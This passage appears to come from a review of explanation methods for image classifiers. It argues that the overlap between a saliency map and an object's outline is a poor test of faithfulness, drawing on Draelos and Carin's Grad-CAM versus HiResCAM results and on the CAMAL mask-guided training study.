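A network may identify trains by their tracks, so Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never judge an explanation's correctness by its overlap with an object's outline. Nobody can draw the correct explanation by hand either, because that would require already knowing which regions the network used, which is what an explanation method is supposed to show.

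Their experiments include a direct comparison. On their two networks without pooling, where HiResCAM is the more faithful method, Draelos and Carin measured how well its maps and Grad-CAM's overlapped the outlines of objects in the VOC validation images, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. These are some of the results for the ResNet-34 variant:

| Class | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
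|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3% | 28.3% |
| Car | 34.1% | 27.8% |
| Person | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Dog | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Train | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| All images | 31.8% | 29.1% |

Someone who chose the explanation method by overlap would pick Grad-CAM, the less faithful one here. The margin was smaller on the DenseNet-121 variant, where Grad-CAM scored 29.4% and HiResCAM 28.9%, and HiResCAM was ahead for 9 of the 20 classes. The results show that ranking maps by overlap can put a less faithful map above a more faithful one, but not that unfaithful maps generally make better masks.

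People judged the maps in much the same way. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers unlabelled Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 combinations of image and class, with five workers judging each pair. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map "more focused" on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. The workers also usually found the Grad-CAM map bigger and rounder. They were asked about the object, not the network, but many researchers judge maps by looking at them in this way and would prefer the wrong one.

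Even when a map is guaranteed to be faithful, low overlap with the object's outline doesn't show that the network relies on the background or on accompanying objects. Draelos and Carin argue that it does, which is the one use of overlap they allow, and they draw this conclusion about their own networks. If a dog covers 100 cells and the network uses only the 30 cells of its head, a faithful map has an overlap of 30%, close to the averages in their experiment, although all the evidence is on the dog. The share of the heat that falls inside the outline would be a better measure, because it would be 100% in this case. That share would still need careful interpretation, since a cell near the edge of the dog may respond to pixels outside the dog.

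### If the network does use the object

Defenders of overlap can reply that it is fair evidence when researchers already know that the network uses the object. Erasing the object and the background separately, for instance, might have shown that only the dog matters. The example of the dog's head can test this reply. Suppose that further erasure has shown that the network relies on the head alone, and compare four possible maps:

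| Map highlights | Overlap (IoU) | Share of heat on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head | 30% | 100% |
| The whole dog | 100% | 100% |
| The whole dog except the head | 70% | 100% |
| Only the grass | 0% | 0% |

The reply is partly right. Both measures identify the map of the grass as wrong, and an explanation method that often produced such maps for this network would be unreliable. But a network that uses the object may not use all of it, and here the correct map has a lower overlap than one that leaves out the only part the network uses. The share of heat on the dog doesn't penalise the correct map, but it can't distinguish that map from the other two.

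The condition is also hard to meet across a whole dataset. A network might recognise most trains by their fronts and a few by the tracks. Overlap would then be misleading for those few images, which are the ones we most need an explanation to reveal.

Overlap is a much better test of a heatmap when the outline encloses the evidence the network uses, rather than what a person would call the object. Researchers can draw such an outline when they plant watermarks that the network cannot answer without, or when they use artificial birds whose parts they can remove one at a time.

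Eshghi and colleagues treat localization, mask quality and faithfulness separately in their review for similar reasons. They also point out that an mIoU score for masks can't be compared with the result of a deletion test.

### Training the network to match the mask

A developer might try to remove the conflict by training the network until its map fits the object. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did this with human-drawn masks and then tested whether the maps had also become more faithful. Let $H_{ij}$ be the Grad-CAM map on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $G_{ij}$ be 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The average heat inside and outside is

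$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij} G_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1 - G_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1 - G_{ij})},$$

and training minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$. The penalty reaches its lowest value, −1, when the whole object is at maximum heat and the background is blank. If the heat covers only a head that makes up 30% of the dog, the penalty is −0.3. The training therefore discourages the network from relying on one part of the dog, as well as from relying on the grass. Hundal and colleagues intend this, because they think reliable decisions should take in the whole object.

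They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound images, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. Across all 18 combinations of network and dataset, average overlap with the masks rose from about 7% with ordinary training to 61%. For a ResNet-18 on the pets, it rose from 10.8% to 67.2%.

The change in faithfulness was much smaller. Hundal and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests, setting the erased pixels to zero:

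| CAMAL compared with | Area under the deletion curve | Area under the insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training guided by CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

All four differences favour CAMAL. The improvement of "over 35%" reported in the abstract is relative to CLIP-guided training, which steers the network's attention towards regions that CLIP highlights. Hundal and colleagues themselves found those regions to be fragmented and sometimes misplaced. A comparison with ordinary training better shows whether fitting a map to a mask makes it more faithful. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL increased overlap almost ninefold but made only modest gains on tests of faithfulness.

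Even the modest gains may not come from better explanations. CAMAL's maps cover the object, so deletion soon removes all of it, which would lower the confidence of almost any competent classifier, whichever part of the object it had used. The tests also compare different networks, which may react differently to blank pixels. A useful control would erase pixels from the ordinary network's images in the order given by the human mask. If that network's confidence fell as fast as CAMAL's, the gain would mostly come from erasing the object rather than scattered or misplaced patches.

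There is some evidence that the training changed more than the heatmaps. Average accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations, including from 71.9% to 83.8% for a ConvNeXt network on the ultrasound images. If the training had only moved the heat, there would be no obvious reason for accuracy to rise. But the masks may have helped in other ways, for example by discouraging the network from memorising its training images. For agents that play the video game Doom, the maps fitted their targets better, but the agents' scores did not reliably improve.

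Higher accuracy doesn't show that the network now uses the whole object or has stopped using the background. As with training for consistent maps, the network may have lowered the penalty just by moving background evidence into other cells. Akter and colleagues, whose tumour classifier appeared earlier, also warn against treating better localization after such training as better faithfulness. One could test whether CAMAL reduces reliance on the background by placing the same pets in front of new backgrounds and comparing how much the ordinary and retrained networks' scores change.
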